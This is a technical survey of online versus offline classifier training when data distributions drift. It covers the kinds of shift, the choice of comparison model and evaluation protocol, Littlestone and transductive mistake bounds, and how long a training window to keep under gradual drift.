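# Online and offline training of classifiers when the data keep changing

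## Online training, offline training and the ways data can change

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam", and a hospital's risk model takes a patient's record and returns "likely to be readmitted" or "unlikely". Engineers usually build a classifier by fitting a model to examples, each a pair (x, y) of an input x and its correct label y, rather than writing the function by hand. They then use the model on inputs that don't have labels yet.

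The fitting can happen in two ways. Offline training works from a stored dataset that is available as a whole, so the training algorithm can go back to any example, in any order, as often as the budget allows. Online training works from a stream, a sequence of examples that arrive in time order, and updates the model as they arrive, usually using each example once or a few times. Son, Lee and Kim (2023), in *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning*, write the two as different kinds of function. An offline learner takes a training set and returns a model. An online learner takes the current model plus one new example and returns a new model, and processing a stream means applying that function over and over. ("Continual learning" is the usual name for research on streams whose source changes, with a strong emphasis on keeping what the model learned earlier.)

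If the source of the examples never changed, the choice between online and offline training would depend mostly on computing resources. Standard theory assumes that one probability distribution P(x, y) produces every example, in training and afterwards, but this is usually false for a stream that runs for years. The distribution therefore has to be indexed by time, with P_t(x, y) as the probability that the source produces input x with label y at time t. Drift is a change in that distribution over time, which *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) writes as P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_{t+1}(X, Y). For example, a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches worked remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it was predicting double the true incidence, as Yao, Choi and colleagues recount in *Wild-Time* (2022).

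### What can change

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x) = P_t(y) · P_t(x | y)

Here P_t(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x, and P_t(x | y) is the probability of input x within class y. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P_t(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P_t(y | x), stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The cartoons look very different from the photographs, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

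Label shift changes P_t(y) but not P_t(x | y). During a flu epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.

In concept shift, P_t(y | x) changes, and so does the correct label for a given input. One of the textbook's examples is what people consider fashionable. The same photograph of a coat can be correctly labeled "fashionable" one year and "dated" a few years later.

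The kinds of shift partly overlap. During the epidemic, a patient whose fever fits both flu and a rarer illness is more likely to have flu than before, so label shift has also changed the best answer for that patient. The names are also inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven for concept shift alone, including "population drift" and "permanent drift", and many writers use "concept drift" for drift of any kind.

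A large change in the inputs may not reduce a classifier's accuracy. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, screened a fraud-detection dataset of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted significantly at the midpoint, yet the classifier showed no consistent loss of accuracy. A change in the inputs can also reduce accuracy considerably, even when every correct label stays the same. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, describe a "zoom-in" case, where new inputs concentrate in a region that the old training data barely covered and where the model has only a rough boundary between classes. Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the inputs alone. If every cat were relabelled "dog" overnight and the pictures stayed the same, no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change.

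Cossu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift, and their distinction is probably more useful than the three names for deciding what to do with old data. Some drift brings new kinds of data but leaves every earlier label correct, so the model should keep what it has learned. Other drift makes earlier labels wrong, so keeping them does harm.

Drift also varies in speed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of sudden drift, because it changed shoppers' behaviour almost at once. Gradual drift can take decades, as in the American high-school yearbook portraits in *Wild-Time*, which show changing fashions from 1930 to 2013. Recurring drift brings back an old distribution, which makes it risky to discard old data. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of public transport, where working-week and weekend patterns alternate.

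### Frozen, retrained and hindsight models

A comparison of online and offline training needs to specify the offline model. Researchers use at least three, often without stating which.

A frozen model is trained offline once, before deployment, and never updated. The textbook's example is a smart cat door delivered with its cat detector already installed. A retrained model is trained from scratch at intervals, each time on all the data so far. A hindsight model is trained offline on the whole stream, including examples that an online learner has not yet received. Nobody can deploy a hindsight model, because those examples do not exist yet when the predictions are due, but it is a convenient benchmark.

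| Model | Examples it may use when it predicts example t |
|---|---|
| Online | 1 to t − 1, in order, once or a few times each |
| Frozen | Only those from before deployment |
| Retrained | Everything up to the latest retraining, in any order, many times |
| Hindsight | The whole stream, including example t and all that follow |

The choice of offline model for comparison can by itself determine the result. Dasari ran the same type of linear classifier over several streams and measured its accuracy after the drift began. On a stream of LendingClub loans, where the task was to predict default, a model updated after every example got 71.5% right, a model retrained on a fixed schedule with no updates in between got 70.4%, and a frozen model got 48.9%. The online model was therefore about 23 points ahead of the frozen model but only about one point ahead of the scheduled one. On network-intrusion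 records, the online model got 96.0%, the scheduled model 84.4% and the frozen model 28.7%. Labels in these runs arrived right after each prediction, which favors the online model. Each retraining also used a buffer of recent examples, so the scheduled model differs slightly from the retrained model in the table.

"Oracle" is an unhelpful name in this area because it suggests foresight that these models don't have. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that updates language models month by month on web text, uses it for a model retrained from scratch on all the data so far. *TiC-CLIP* (2023), an earlier benchmark for models of images and text, does the same. Other work, such as *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023), treats training on all the data so far as the upper bound for judging other methods. That is reasonable where old labels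 stay correct, but wrong under concept shift, where they can become incorrect.

Theorists mostly compare with hindsight. Their measure is regret, the online learner's total loss minus that of a stated comparison:

regret = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − Σ ℓ_t(u)

Both sums run over the whole stream. ℓ_t is the loss on example t, w_t is the online model at that moment, and u is one fixed model, classically the best one in hindsight. That best u has a large advantage because it is chosen with every label known, but it is also limited because it must stay the same throughout the stream. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) calls it unrealistic to expect any single decision to do well throughout a changing stream, and *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (2026) finds the fixed comparison inadequate as a guide to designing algorithms for such streams.

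### The next example, past data and the distant future

The two models being compared also need a common test. Next-example accuracy measures how well a model predicts each new example's label before training on it. A test on past data runs the final model on examples from the whole stream so far, or on held-out examples like them. A test on the distant future stops training at some date and evaluates the model on data from well after it. For instance, the main *Wild-Time* test on yearbook portraits trains on photographs from before 1970 and tests on later ones. The second *Wild-Time* protocol updates the model at every time step and tests it on the next few steps, which places it between next-example accuracy and a test on the distant future.

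These tests can give very different results. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) built a classifier for a stream of landmark photographs that trains only on the most recent examples. Its next-example accuracy was 82%, but its accuracy on past data was 5%. They built it to point out that the same landmark tends to come up several times in a row in the stream, presumably because people upload photographs of one place together. A "blind" classifier that ignores the picture and repeats the last label gets 50% right, even though there are 10,788 landmarks.

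So published gaps between online and offline accuracy should be read with care. In *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) trained models to predict the place where a photograph was taken, using about 37 million dated photographs. Their best online model reached an average next-example accuracy of 70%, and they report that ordinary shuffled training gives 10 to 20% on held-out images. The gap doesn't measure the advantage of online training, because the two figures come from different tests. A model can score higher on the next-example test by following runs of nearby photographs, and a version of their model that had no access to the images still scored 18%.

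Even with one kind of model and one training stream, which training method does better can depend on the subject of the test. Li and colleagues tried replay, which mixes stored old examples into training on new ones. It helped on slow-moving subjects such as mathematics and hurt on fast-moving ones such as PyTorch, a programming library with frequent releases. Whether online or offline training does better therefore depends on both the methods compared and the test used.

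### Two streams of 1,000 examples

Two streams of 1,000 examples, small enough to check by hand, illustrate these distinctions. In stream A, input a appears 800 times with label 1, and then input b appears 200 times with label 0. In stream B, the input is always a, with label 1 for the first 800 examples and label 0 for the last 200. Stream A adds a new input without contradicting the earlier examples, while stream B is concept shift because the label for the same input changes.

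Two learners work through each stream. The all-data learner counts the labels each input has had since the start and predicts the majority label. The last-100 learner does the same with only the latest 100 examples. Both predict 1 before any data arrive and break ties in favor of the newer label. For an input with no record, they predict the most common label on record.

| Test | A, all data | A, last 100 | B, all data | B, last 100 |
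|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next example, over the whole stream | 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% | 95% |
| All 1,000 past examples, after the end | 100% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Later appearances of a, with its latest label and no more updates | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On stream A each learner makes one mistake, at the first b, so their next-example accuracy is the same. They would differ if a returned. The latest 100 examples are all b, so the last-100 learner has no record of a and predicts 0 for it, while the all-data learner predicts correctly. The last-100 learner would recover after one mistake if labels arrived immediately, but it would make about 50 mistakes in a row if they arrived 50 examples late.

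On stream B, the last-100 learner is wrong on the first 50 examples after the switch, until zeros fill half its window, and is right from then on. The all-data learner is wrong on all 200 examples after the switch. If the zeros continued, it would be wrong on another 600, until there were as many zeros as the 800 ones. Yet on past data with the original labels, the all-data learner scores 80% and the last-100 learner 20%, because most of those labels match the outdated answer. If the same examples are relabeled by the current rule, the all-data learner scores 0% and the last-100 learner 100%.

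The comparisons also give different results on stream B. A model frozen after example 800 gets none of the last 200 right. The best fixed rule in hindsight is "always 1", which makes 200 mistakes. The last-100 learner makes 50, so its regret against that rule is −150, even though the rule was chosen with knowledge of every label. Its regret is +50 against a comparison that can change rules at example 801 and so makes no mistakes.

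The all-data learner is both online and retrained, because updating its counts one example at a time gives exactly the same model as starting from scratch. Neural networks lack this property, and training them on later data can make them less accurate on earlier data, which researchers call forgetting. The window length of 100 is arbitrary, and a longer window would have taken longer to recover on stream B.

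### Limits on storing and retraining

With 1,000 examples, anyone could keep the whole stream, retrain after every arrival and decide later which data to trust. Storage is the traditional limit for larger systems, but it now matters less. In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) estimated that storing a stream of 39 million images costs about $100, while training a standard online method on it costs over $2,000, which makes computation the tighter constraint. Privacy can rule out storage however cheap it is. *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition* (2026) deals with motion sensors on wearable devices, where replaying stored recordings added 12 points of accuracy on one dataset but meant keeping raw records of people's movements. Hammoud and colleagues object that deleting the data does not guarantee privacy,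 since training examples can sometimes be reconstructed from a model's weights. Delayed labels limit online and retrained models alike. After an operation, weeks of checks may pass before doctors can label a case "recovery" or "complication", and by then new patients may be following a different pattern. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of delay on a small network trained on a stream of photographs labelled by place. Next-example accuracy fell from 20.2% to 11.7% when labels came 100 steps late, and about half of that fall occurred with a delay of only 10 steps.

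## Worst-case theory: what it costs not to know which inputs are coming

A hindsight model has access to later inputs and their labels that an online learner lacks. Learning theorists separate the effects of the two by studying a learner that is given every later input in advance but none of the labels. The number of extra mistakes an ordinary online learner makes compared with this one measures the effect of not having the inputs in advance.

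### Littlestone's game

In 1987 Nick Littlestone described online classification as a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a class H of rules, each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. Every round has the same steps:

1. The adversary picks an input.
2. The learner predicts its label.
3. The adversary reveals the label, which can be either one as long as some rule in H agrees with every label so far.

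The learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible, so the game measures worst-case accuracy on the next example. Step 3 requires a single rule to fit the whole stream, which excludes concept shift. But the inputs can change arbitrarily, which makes the game an extreme form of covariate shift.

The result depends on how rich H is. If H contained every possible rule, old labels would carry no information about a new input, and the adversary could contradict every prediction. Theorists measure richness in two ways. One is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that H "shatters". H shatters a set of k inputs if it contains a rule for each of the 2^k ways to label them.

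The Littlestone dimension uses a tree instead of a set. Each node holds an input and has one branch for label 0 and one for label 1, so the next input can depend on the previous label. H shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in H agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the number of inputs on each path of the deepest complete tree that H shatters. Any shattered set can be made into a shattered tree by assigning one of its inputs to each level and using that input at every node on the level, so the VC dimension can't exceed the Littlestone dimension. Shattering a tree with d inputs on each path takes 2^d different rules, so the Littlestone dimension can't exceed log₂|H|. These bounds together give VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log₂|H|, the chain in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017).

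Littlestone proved that the best possible learner makes exactly d mistakes in the worst case, where d is the Littlestone dimension. The adversary can force d mistakes by walking down the tree, always taking the branch that contradicts the prediction. The learner can keep to d mistakes with an algorithm that *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) calls the Standard Optimal Algorithm. It divides the rules consistent with the labels so far into those that assign 0 to the current input and those that assign 1, and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the full set of remaining rules, because joining their trees under the current input would make a tree one level too deep for that set. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one, and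 at dimension zero they all agree.

### Thresholds on a line

A threshold rule assigns 1 to every number at or above some threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 to every number below it. The class of all such rules has VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label, but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger.

Threshold classifiers have infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose the adversary starts with 0.5 and the learner predicts 1. The adversary reveals 0, so the threshold is above 0.5, and the next point is 0.75. If the learner now predicts 0, the adversary reveals 1 and moves to 0.625. The interval that can contain the threshold halves every round, but it always has room for another point, so the learner can be wrong in every round.

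After 20 rounds the learner has located the threshold to within a millionth. It would be more than 99.9999% accurate on points spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its next-example accuracy is zero because the adversary picks every point from the interval where the threshold could still lie.

Now suppose the learner gets a list of 1,023 points before the game starts. A threshold can label them in only 1,024 ways, because the labeling depends only on how many points fall below it. The learner can use the halving algorithm, which keeps every labeling that fits so far and predicts the majority label among them. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining labelings, so after 10 mistakes only one of the 1,024 is left. Without the list, the adversary could have forced 1,023 mistakes.

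The adversary can still force all 10 mistakes by listing the middle point first, then the two quarter points, then the four remaining eighths, and so on. At each level, the earlier labels determine the label of every point but one.

The learner makes fewer mistakes because it sees the list of inputs in advance. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* that forcing the adversary to fix the inputs in advance isn't enough. If the adversary reveals them one at a time, it can simulate a deterministic learner beforehand, find the sequence that defeats it and commit to that sequence. A learner that randomizes does better, but on a random path down the tree it is still wrong half the time on average, or about 512 times in 1,023 rounds.

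### Three growth rates

Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour introduced the version of the game in which the learner knows the whole sequence of inputs from the start in *Online Learning Versus Offline Learning* (1997). They called it the "off-line" model, but it differs from offline training because the labels still arrive one at a time and the learner updates after each. Later writers mostly call it transductive online learning, where "transductive" means predicting labels for particular known inputs.

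*A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) gives the example of an airport that has to decide each day whether to schedule extra passport officers. The airport has the flight schedule long in advance, but it finds out only on the day whether passenger numbers are normal or high.

They proved that the worst-case number of mistakes on a list of n inputs can grow in only three ways. The table compares their result with the ordinary online game, for n no larger than the number of possible inputs.

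| Class of rules | Mistakes, inputs unseen | Mistakes, inputs known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite VC dimension | n | n |
| Finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | n | Order log n |
| Finite Littlestone dimension d | At most d | At most a constant, itself no larger than d |

If H has infinite VC dimension, the adversary can, for any n, list n inputs that H shatters and then contradict every prediction, so the list doesn't help the learner.

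Thresholds belong in the middle row, where advance knowledge makes the largest difference. By the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, a class of VC dimension v can label n inputs in at most (en/v)^v ways, where e ≈ 2.718, so halving makes at most v·log₂(en/v) mistakes. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million inputs, that is about 180 mistakes, whereas an adversary could force a million if the learner had not seen the inputs in advance.

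No class has a rate between these, such as √n.

### From d mistakes to √d

In the last row of the table, the worst-case number of mistakes without the list is already a finite number d, and the list can only reduce it. For some classes the list doesn't help at all. If H contains every possible rule on d inputs, the adversary can list those inputs and still force d mistakes.

How much the list can help in the best case was an open question for 30 years. Ben-David and colleagues found classes where it cut the number of mistakes to two-thirds of d, and proved that the number could never go below order √(log d). Hanneke and colleagues raised that lower bound to order log d. Chase and colleagues settled the question by proving that for every class, the adversary can force order √d mistakes even though the learner knows the inputs, and that for every d there is a class where the learner can keep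 mistakes to order √d. Their explicit lower bound is √d/10 mistakes when d is at least 800.

The proof of the lower bound depends on when the adversary should choose not to force a mistake. If d = 10,000, the adversary first discards rules until exactly one remains for each path down the mistake tree, which leaves about 2^10,000 rules. Discarding rules can only help the learner, so a lower bound for the smaller class also holds for the full one. After that, whenever the remaining rules disagree about the next input, the adversary can force a mistake by revealing the opposite of the learner's prediction.

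Forcing a mistake on every input would be a poor strategy for the adversary. Suppose one surviving rule assigns 1 to the next input and all the others assign 0. If the learner predicts 0 and the adversary reveals 1, only one rule survives and the learner makes no more mistakes. The adversary therefore computes the fraction of surviving rules that assign 1. If the fraction lies between ε and 1 − ε, the adversary forces a mistake. Otherwise it reveals the majority label. Chase and colleagues set ε = 2^(−√d/2), which is 2^−50 when d = 10,000.

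A forced mistake leaves at least a fraction ε of the surviving rules, and a declined round leaves at least 1 − ε. After n rounds with M forced mistakes,

surviving rules ≥ 2^d · ε^M · (1 − ε)^(n − M)

So the adversary uses up at most 50 halvings to force each mistake in this example. Declined rounds use up almost none, provided there aren't too many.

The adversary also has to write the list before the game starts. The list must be fairly short, so that the adversary loses little in the declined rounds, but it must also contain every input on the tree path of whichever rule the labels end up following. The labels along a complete path identify a single rule, so exactly one rule remains at the end.

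To write such a list, the adversary simulates how it would play against every possible series of predictions. The simulation branches only where the adversary would force a mistake, because those are the only points where the label depends on the prediction. If the simulation allows for up to √d/10 forced mistakes (10 in this example), the list has fewer than (d + 1) · 2^(√d/10 + 1) inputs, or about 20 million.

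If the adversary had forced only 10 mistakes, those mistakes would account for at most 500 halvings, and 20 million declined rounds would remove a negligible share of the rules. But getting from 2^10,000 rules down to one takes 10,000 halvings, so the adversary must have forced more than 10 mistakes.

For the other half of the theorem, Chase and colleagues had to find a class where the list helps as much as possible. An adversary who publishes the inputs has to list many paths down the tree, because on a single path each input would reveal the label of the one before it. Most of the listed inputs therefore lie off the path of the true rule. In the class they built, each rule's off-path labels are random but nearly always 0, with a probability of about 2^(−√d) of being 1. A learner that predicts 0 on these inputs is rarely wrong, and it can gradually identify the true rule from the revealed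 labels.

Two ways of writing the number 53 illustrate the idea, though both carry the same information. In binary it is 110101, and someone guessing the digits one by one can be wrong six times. If it is written instead as a string of 64 digits with a single 1 whose position gives the number, the guesser makes at most one mistake by always saying 0.

The class is artificial and needs about 2^d different inputs. Knowing the inputs in advance may help much less with an ordinary class. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the √d bound.

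### When the inputs are a random sample

If each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, an online learner can do well on thresholds without knowing the inputs in advance. One such learner predicts 1 only for points at or above the smallest point it has seen with label 1. It makes a mistake in round t only if the new point is the smallest 1-labeled point so far. Because the points come in random order, the chance of that is at most 1/t. Adding these chances over 1,023 rounds gives at most about 7.5 mistakes on average.

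The same learner gets every one of the same 1,023 points wrong if they arrive in descending order and all have label 1. The correct rule is fixed in both cases, and only the order of the inputs differs.

When inputs are drawn independently, the VC dimension determines whether a class is learnable, and knowing the inputs in advance hardly helps. Chase and colleagues note that the hardest cases in this setting include ones where the learner already knows the input distribution and could generate any number of unlabeled examples.

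Independent draws also allow a guarantee about the stream to become a guarantee about future data, a step called online-to-batch conversion. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, gave the standard treatment. An online learner that goes once through n examples produces a series of models, and it tests each one on an example that had no part in training it. Every test is therefore a fair, if noisy, measurement of that model's true error. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

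average true error of the n models ≤ (total loss of the best fixed rule + regret) / n + √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

The left side is the expected error of a model picked at random from the series. If regret grows more slowly than n, the bound approaches the average loss of the best fixed rule. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term adds about 2.4 percentage points.

When some rule is perfect and the Littlestone dimension is d, the conversion needs at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε with probability at least 1 − δ, according to a version of the result in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). So any class that is learnable online is also learnable from a random sample. Thresholds show that the reverse is false. However, Kakade and Kalai (2005), in *From Batch to Transductive Online Learning*, found an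 efficient conversion from offline to online learning that works if the learner knows the future inputs.

The conversion fails under drift because the next example no longer represents the data the model will later be used on. Next-example accuracy can then be misleading, as it was for the landmark classifier. Theorists have separate bounds for slowly changing distributions.

The results so far assume that some rule in H makes no mistakes. Without that assumption, theorists bound regret, which is how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best fixed rule in H. Hanneke and colleagues compare the two games on this measure. The worst-case regret is of order √(d·n), where d is the Littlestone dimension if the learner doesn't know the inputs in advance and, up to a logarithmic factor in the bound, the VC dimension if it does.

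Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, reach a similar rate without a list. The inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution, but an adversary sees each input and the whole history before setting the losses for the two possible predictions. Regret is still of order √(n · VC dimension), up to logarithmic factors. Adversarial labels alone therefore don't produce the gap between the two dimensions, and unpredictable inputs seem to be its main cause.

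In each round, the algorithm adds random noise to the record of past losses and picks the rule that best fits the noisy record. In practice, this means refitting to all the past data for every prediction, which is closer to retraining a model, though theorists call it online learning.

### When the inputs are partly predictable

Most real streams lie between a random sample and an adversary's choice. In *Online Classification with Predictions*, Raman and Tewari (2024) give the learner a forecasting program that predicts all the remaining inputs and revises its forecast after an error. In their example, the learner predicts snowfall from daily temperatures and has access to temperature forecasts.

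The basic method treats the forecast as the true list of inputs. The learner runs a transductive algorithm on the forecast inputs until the forecast is wrong, then starts a fresh copy on the revised forecast. With m forecasting errors it needs at most m + 1 copies, so if each copy makes at most B mistakes, the total is at most (m + 1)·B. A weighted vote among this method, a refinement of it and Littlestone's algorithm makes at most 3d + 5 mistakes, however bad the forecasts are.

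For a class with a finite VC dimension v, the number of mistakes over n rounds is at most of order v·(m + 1)·log₂(n/(m + 1)), plus a log₂ n term. If forecasting errors become rare as the stream goes on, the fraction of rounds with a mistake goes to zero, even for thresholds.

Raman and Tewari proved that, for thresholds, forecasting errors can multiply the number of labeling mistakes rather than just add to it. With 9 forecasting errors in 10,230 rounds, an adversary can force about 50 mistakes on average. The halving algorithm would make at most 13 if it had a perfect forecast of all 10,230 points.

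The forecast must also match each input exactly. That is possible for a schedule or a short list of categories, but no program can forecast every pixel of the next photograph in a stream, so every photograph would count as an error. Raman and Tewari acknowledge that the measure may be unrealistic for continuous inputs.

Other theorists assume "smoothed" inputs, where the adversary chooses a distribution for each input but can't concentrate it too much on any small region. On the threshold line, such an adversary can't keep placing inputs in an interval a millionth wide. Under this assumption, a finite VC dimension is enough for online learning.

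### Neural networks

None of these bounds predicts how many mistakes a particular neural network will make, mainly because a network can represent so many different functions. If a network can fit every labeling of some set of n inputs, its VC dimension is at least n, so an adversary who presents those inputs can force n mistakes on any learner for the network's class of functions.

The Littlestone dimension doesn't give a useful number either. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^16,000,000 rules, so the dimension is at most 16 million. The resulting mistake bound is finite, but it would still hold if the learner got every one of the first 16 million examples wrong.

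Even for small classes, the bounds can be too loose to guarantee anything at realistic stream lengths. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million rounds, Buzaglo and Hazan's formula, with its logarithmic factors and a constant of 1, gives a regret bound of about two million, which is more than the number of rounds. Their theorem describes how regret grows on very long streams.

The best mistake bounds also assume learners that work quite differently from neural networks. Halving needs a vote among all the surviving rules, while training a network produces one set of weights that fits the data reasonably well. *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning* (Wu, 2026) examines how many more mistakes a learner makes when it can't count rules. The learner knows the number of inputs, n, in advance and can request the rule that best fits any weighted set of labels, but it has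 no other access to the class. For any fixed polynomial number of requests, there are classes of N rules on which it makes on the order of √(n log N) mistakes, while halving makes at most log₂ N. With a million inputs and 2^1,000 rules, halving makes at most 1,000 mistakes, while √(n log N) is about 32,000, ignoring constant factors.

Wu's result is also a worst case, over classes built to make the right rule hard to find with this kind of request. Real tasks may be much easier. Real adversaries, such as malware authors, are unlikely to find the worst possible input every time, although they adapt to the classifiers they face.

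The theory also doesn't account for forgetting. A halving learner never brings back a rule that an earlier label eliminated, so it never loses what it has learned. A network trained by gradient updates can forget, because each update changes the same weights that store what it learned earlier.

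## Theory of gradual change: how much old data to keep

Many real sources change a little at a time, whereas a worst-case adversary can change the inputs completely from one example to the next. Recent examples from a slowly changing source still carry information about the present. Theorists model gradual change by limiting how far the distribution can move per step. Helmbold and Long proposed the first such model, as Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues recount in *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift* (2010). In that model, the input distribution stays fixed and the correct rule changes slowly. Bartlett then allowed inputs and labels to change together.

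In Bartlett's version, the learner receives one example at each step t, drawn independently from P_t, and no event's probability changes by more than Δ between consecutive steps. A fixed classifier's error rate therefore changes by at most Δ per step. The learner chooses a rule from a class of VC dimension ν. The rule's excess error is its error rate on the current distribution minus that of the best rule in the class. The labels can be noisy, so even the best rule may make mistakes.

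### The best window

Suppose the learner looks only at the last r examples and picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, divide its error into two parts.

The statistical error comes from having a limited sample. With r examples, the observed error rate of every rule in the class is within about √(ν/r) of its true average over the window.

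The drift error comes from the age of the examples. An example that is i steps old comes from a distribution that can differ from the current one by iΔ. Averaged over the window, that changes a rule's error rate by up to about rΔ/2, which is of order rΔ. With all constants set to one,

excess error ≤ √(ν/r) + rΔ

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

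−½ · √ν · r^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, so r = (ν / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

Substituting this r into the bound gives about 1.9 · (νΔ)^(1/3). The best window is therefore of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), and the error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3). The table shows the calculation for ν = 10 and Δ = 0.00001.

| Window r | Statistical error | Drift error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
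| 2,900 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.01 |

No error rate can exceed 1, so the last row gives no information. The assumptions allow a model trained on 100,000 examples to do badly, but the row doesn't prove that it would.

Training on all past data isn't always the best a learner can do, however much computing power it has. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct threshold moves from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.00001, which takes 50,000 examples. A model retrained on all of them puts its threshold near 0.25, because inputs above that point had label 1 for most of the stream, and it gets about 25% of new inputs wrong. A model trained on only the last 2,900 examples lags by about half a window and gets about 1.5% wrong.

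Slower drift justifies a longer window, but the bound shrinks proportionally less than Δ. If Δ falls by a factor of eight, the best window becomes four times as long and the bound halves.

### How much error is unavoidable

Mazzetto and Upfal show that no method can improve on the cube root by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a drifting stream on which its excess error is of this order with probability at least 1/8.

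The rate is better if the labels at each step fit some rule in the class perfectly. A mistake is then strong evidence against a rule, and the statistical error falls to about ν/r, ignoring logarithmic factors. Balancing ν/r against rΔ gives a window of √(ν/Δ) and an error of order √(νΔ). With the numbers in the table, the window is 1,000 examples and the error bound is 0.02.

Even without noise, some error remains because a recent change can be too small to have shown up in the examples. Suppose the inputs fall into ν separate regions and nothing changes until 1,000 steps ago, when a coin flip for each region decides whether the labels in a thin strip at its edge start to switch. If they do, the switched part of the strip grows by Δ/ν per step. With ν = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, each strip ends up containing 0.1% of all inputs, and the learner has received an average of only 0.5 examples that would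 reveal each coin flip. It has no evidence about roughly six strips in ten and must guess, so it gets about 0.3% of inputs wrong on average. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a similar construction in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* to prove a lower bound of order √(νΔ).

They also show that √(νΔ) is still achievable, up to logarithmic factors, when labels are flipped at random, provided the chance of a flip stays well below one half for every input. The cube root comes from allowing arbitrary label noise. However, the methods with these guarantees search the whole class for the best rule, which can take exponential time.

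For linear classifiers, when every example is at least a distance γ from the boundary, Ma and colleagues found a fast algorithm that tolerates such random flips. Its error is at most the maximum flip rate plus a term of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, up to logarithmic factors. They also give evidence, conditional on a conjecture about computational hardness, that no fast algorithm can improve on Δ^(1/3). At Δ = 0.00001, Δ^(1/3) is about seven times Δ^(1/2), so limiting computation could increase the error substantially.

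### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best window requires Δ, which nobody knows in practice. Estimating Δ directly is often impossible, because each distribution gives only one example before it changes.

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, found a way around this for cases where some rule fits the labels perfectly at each step. Roughly, their method uses the longest recent window that a single rule can fit with few mistakes. If the labels are noisy, though, mistakes accumulate even when nothing has changed, and the method can't distinguish mistakes caused by noise from those caused by change.

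Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm also works with noisy labels:

1. Start with a window of r = 1.
2. For every rule in the class, compare its error rate on the last r examples with its error rate on the last 2r, and find the largest difference.
3. If the difference is small enough to be sampling error, double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise stop, and train on the last r examples. The algorithm also stops when doubling would need more data than exist.

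For many classes of rules, step 2 can be done with one training run instead of checking every rule. The algorithm takes the last 2r examples, flips the labels of the newer half and looks for the rule that fits this mixture best. If nothing has changed, no rule can fit the mixture well, because a rule that is right on the older half is wrong on the flipped labels of the newer half. If a rule does fit well, its error rate on the original labels must differ between the two halves, which is evidence of drift.

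The rule "always 0" illustrates the algorithm on stream B from the first section, where the label of a single input switches from 1 to 0 after example 800. After example 1,000, the rule makes no mistakes on the last 128 examples and is wrong on 22% of the last 256. Suppose the allowance for sampling error is 4/√r, which is 0.35 at r = 128. The difference of 0.22 is within the allowance, so the algorithm doubles the window to 256. The rule is wrong on 61% of the last 512 examples, and the difference of 0.39 exceeds the new allowance of 0.25. The algorithm therefore stops at 256 examples, of which 200 have the new label, and correctly predicts 0, whereas training on all the data would give 1.

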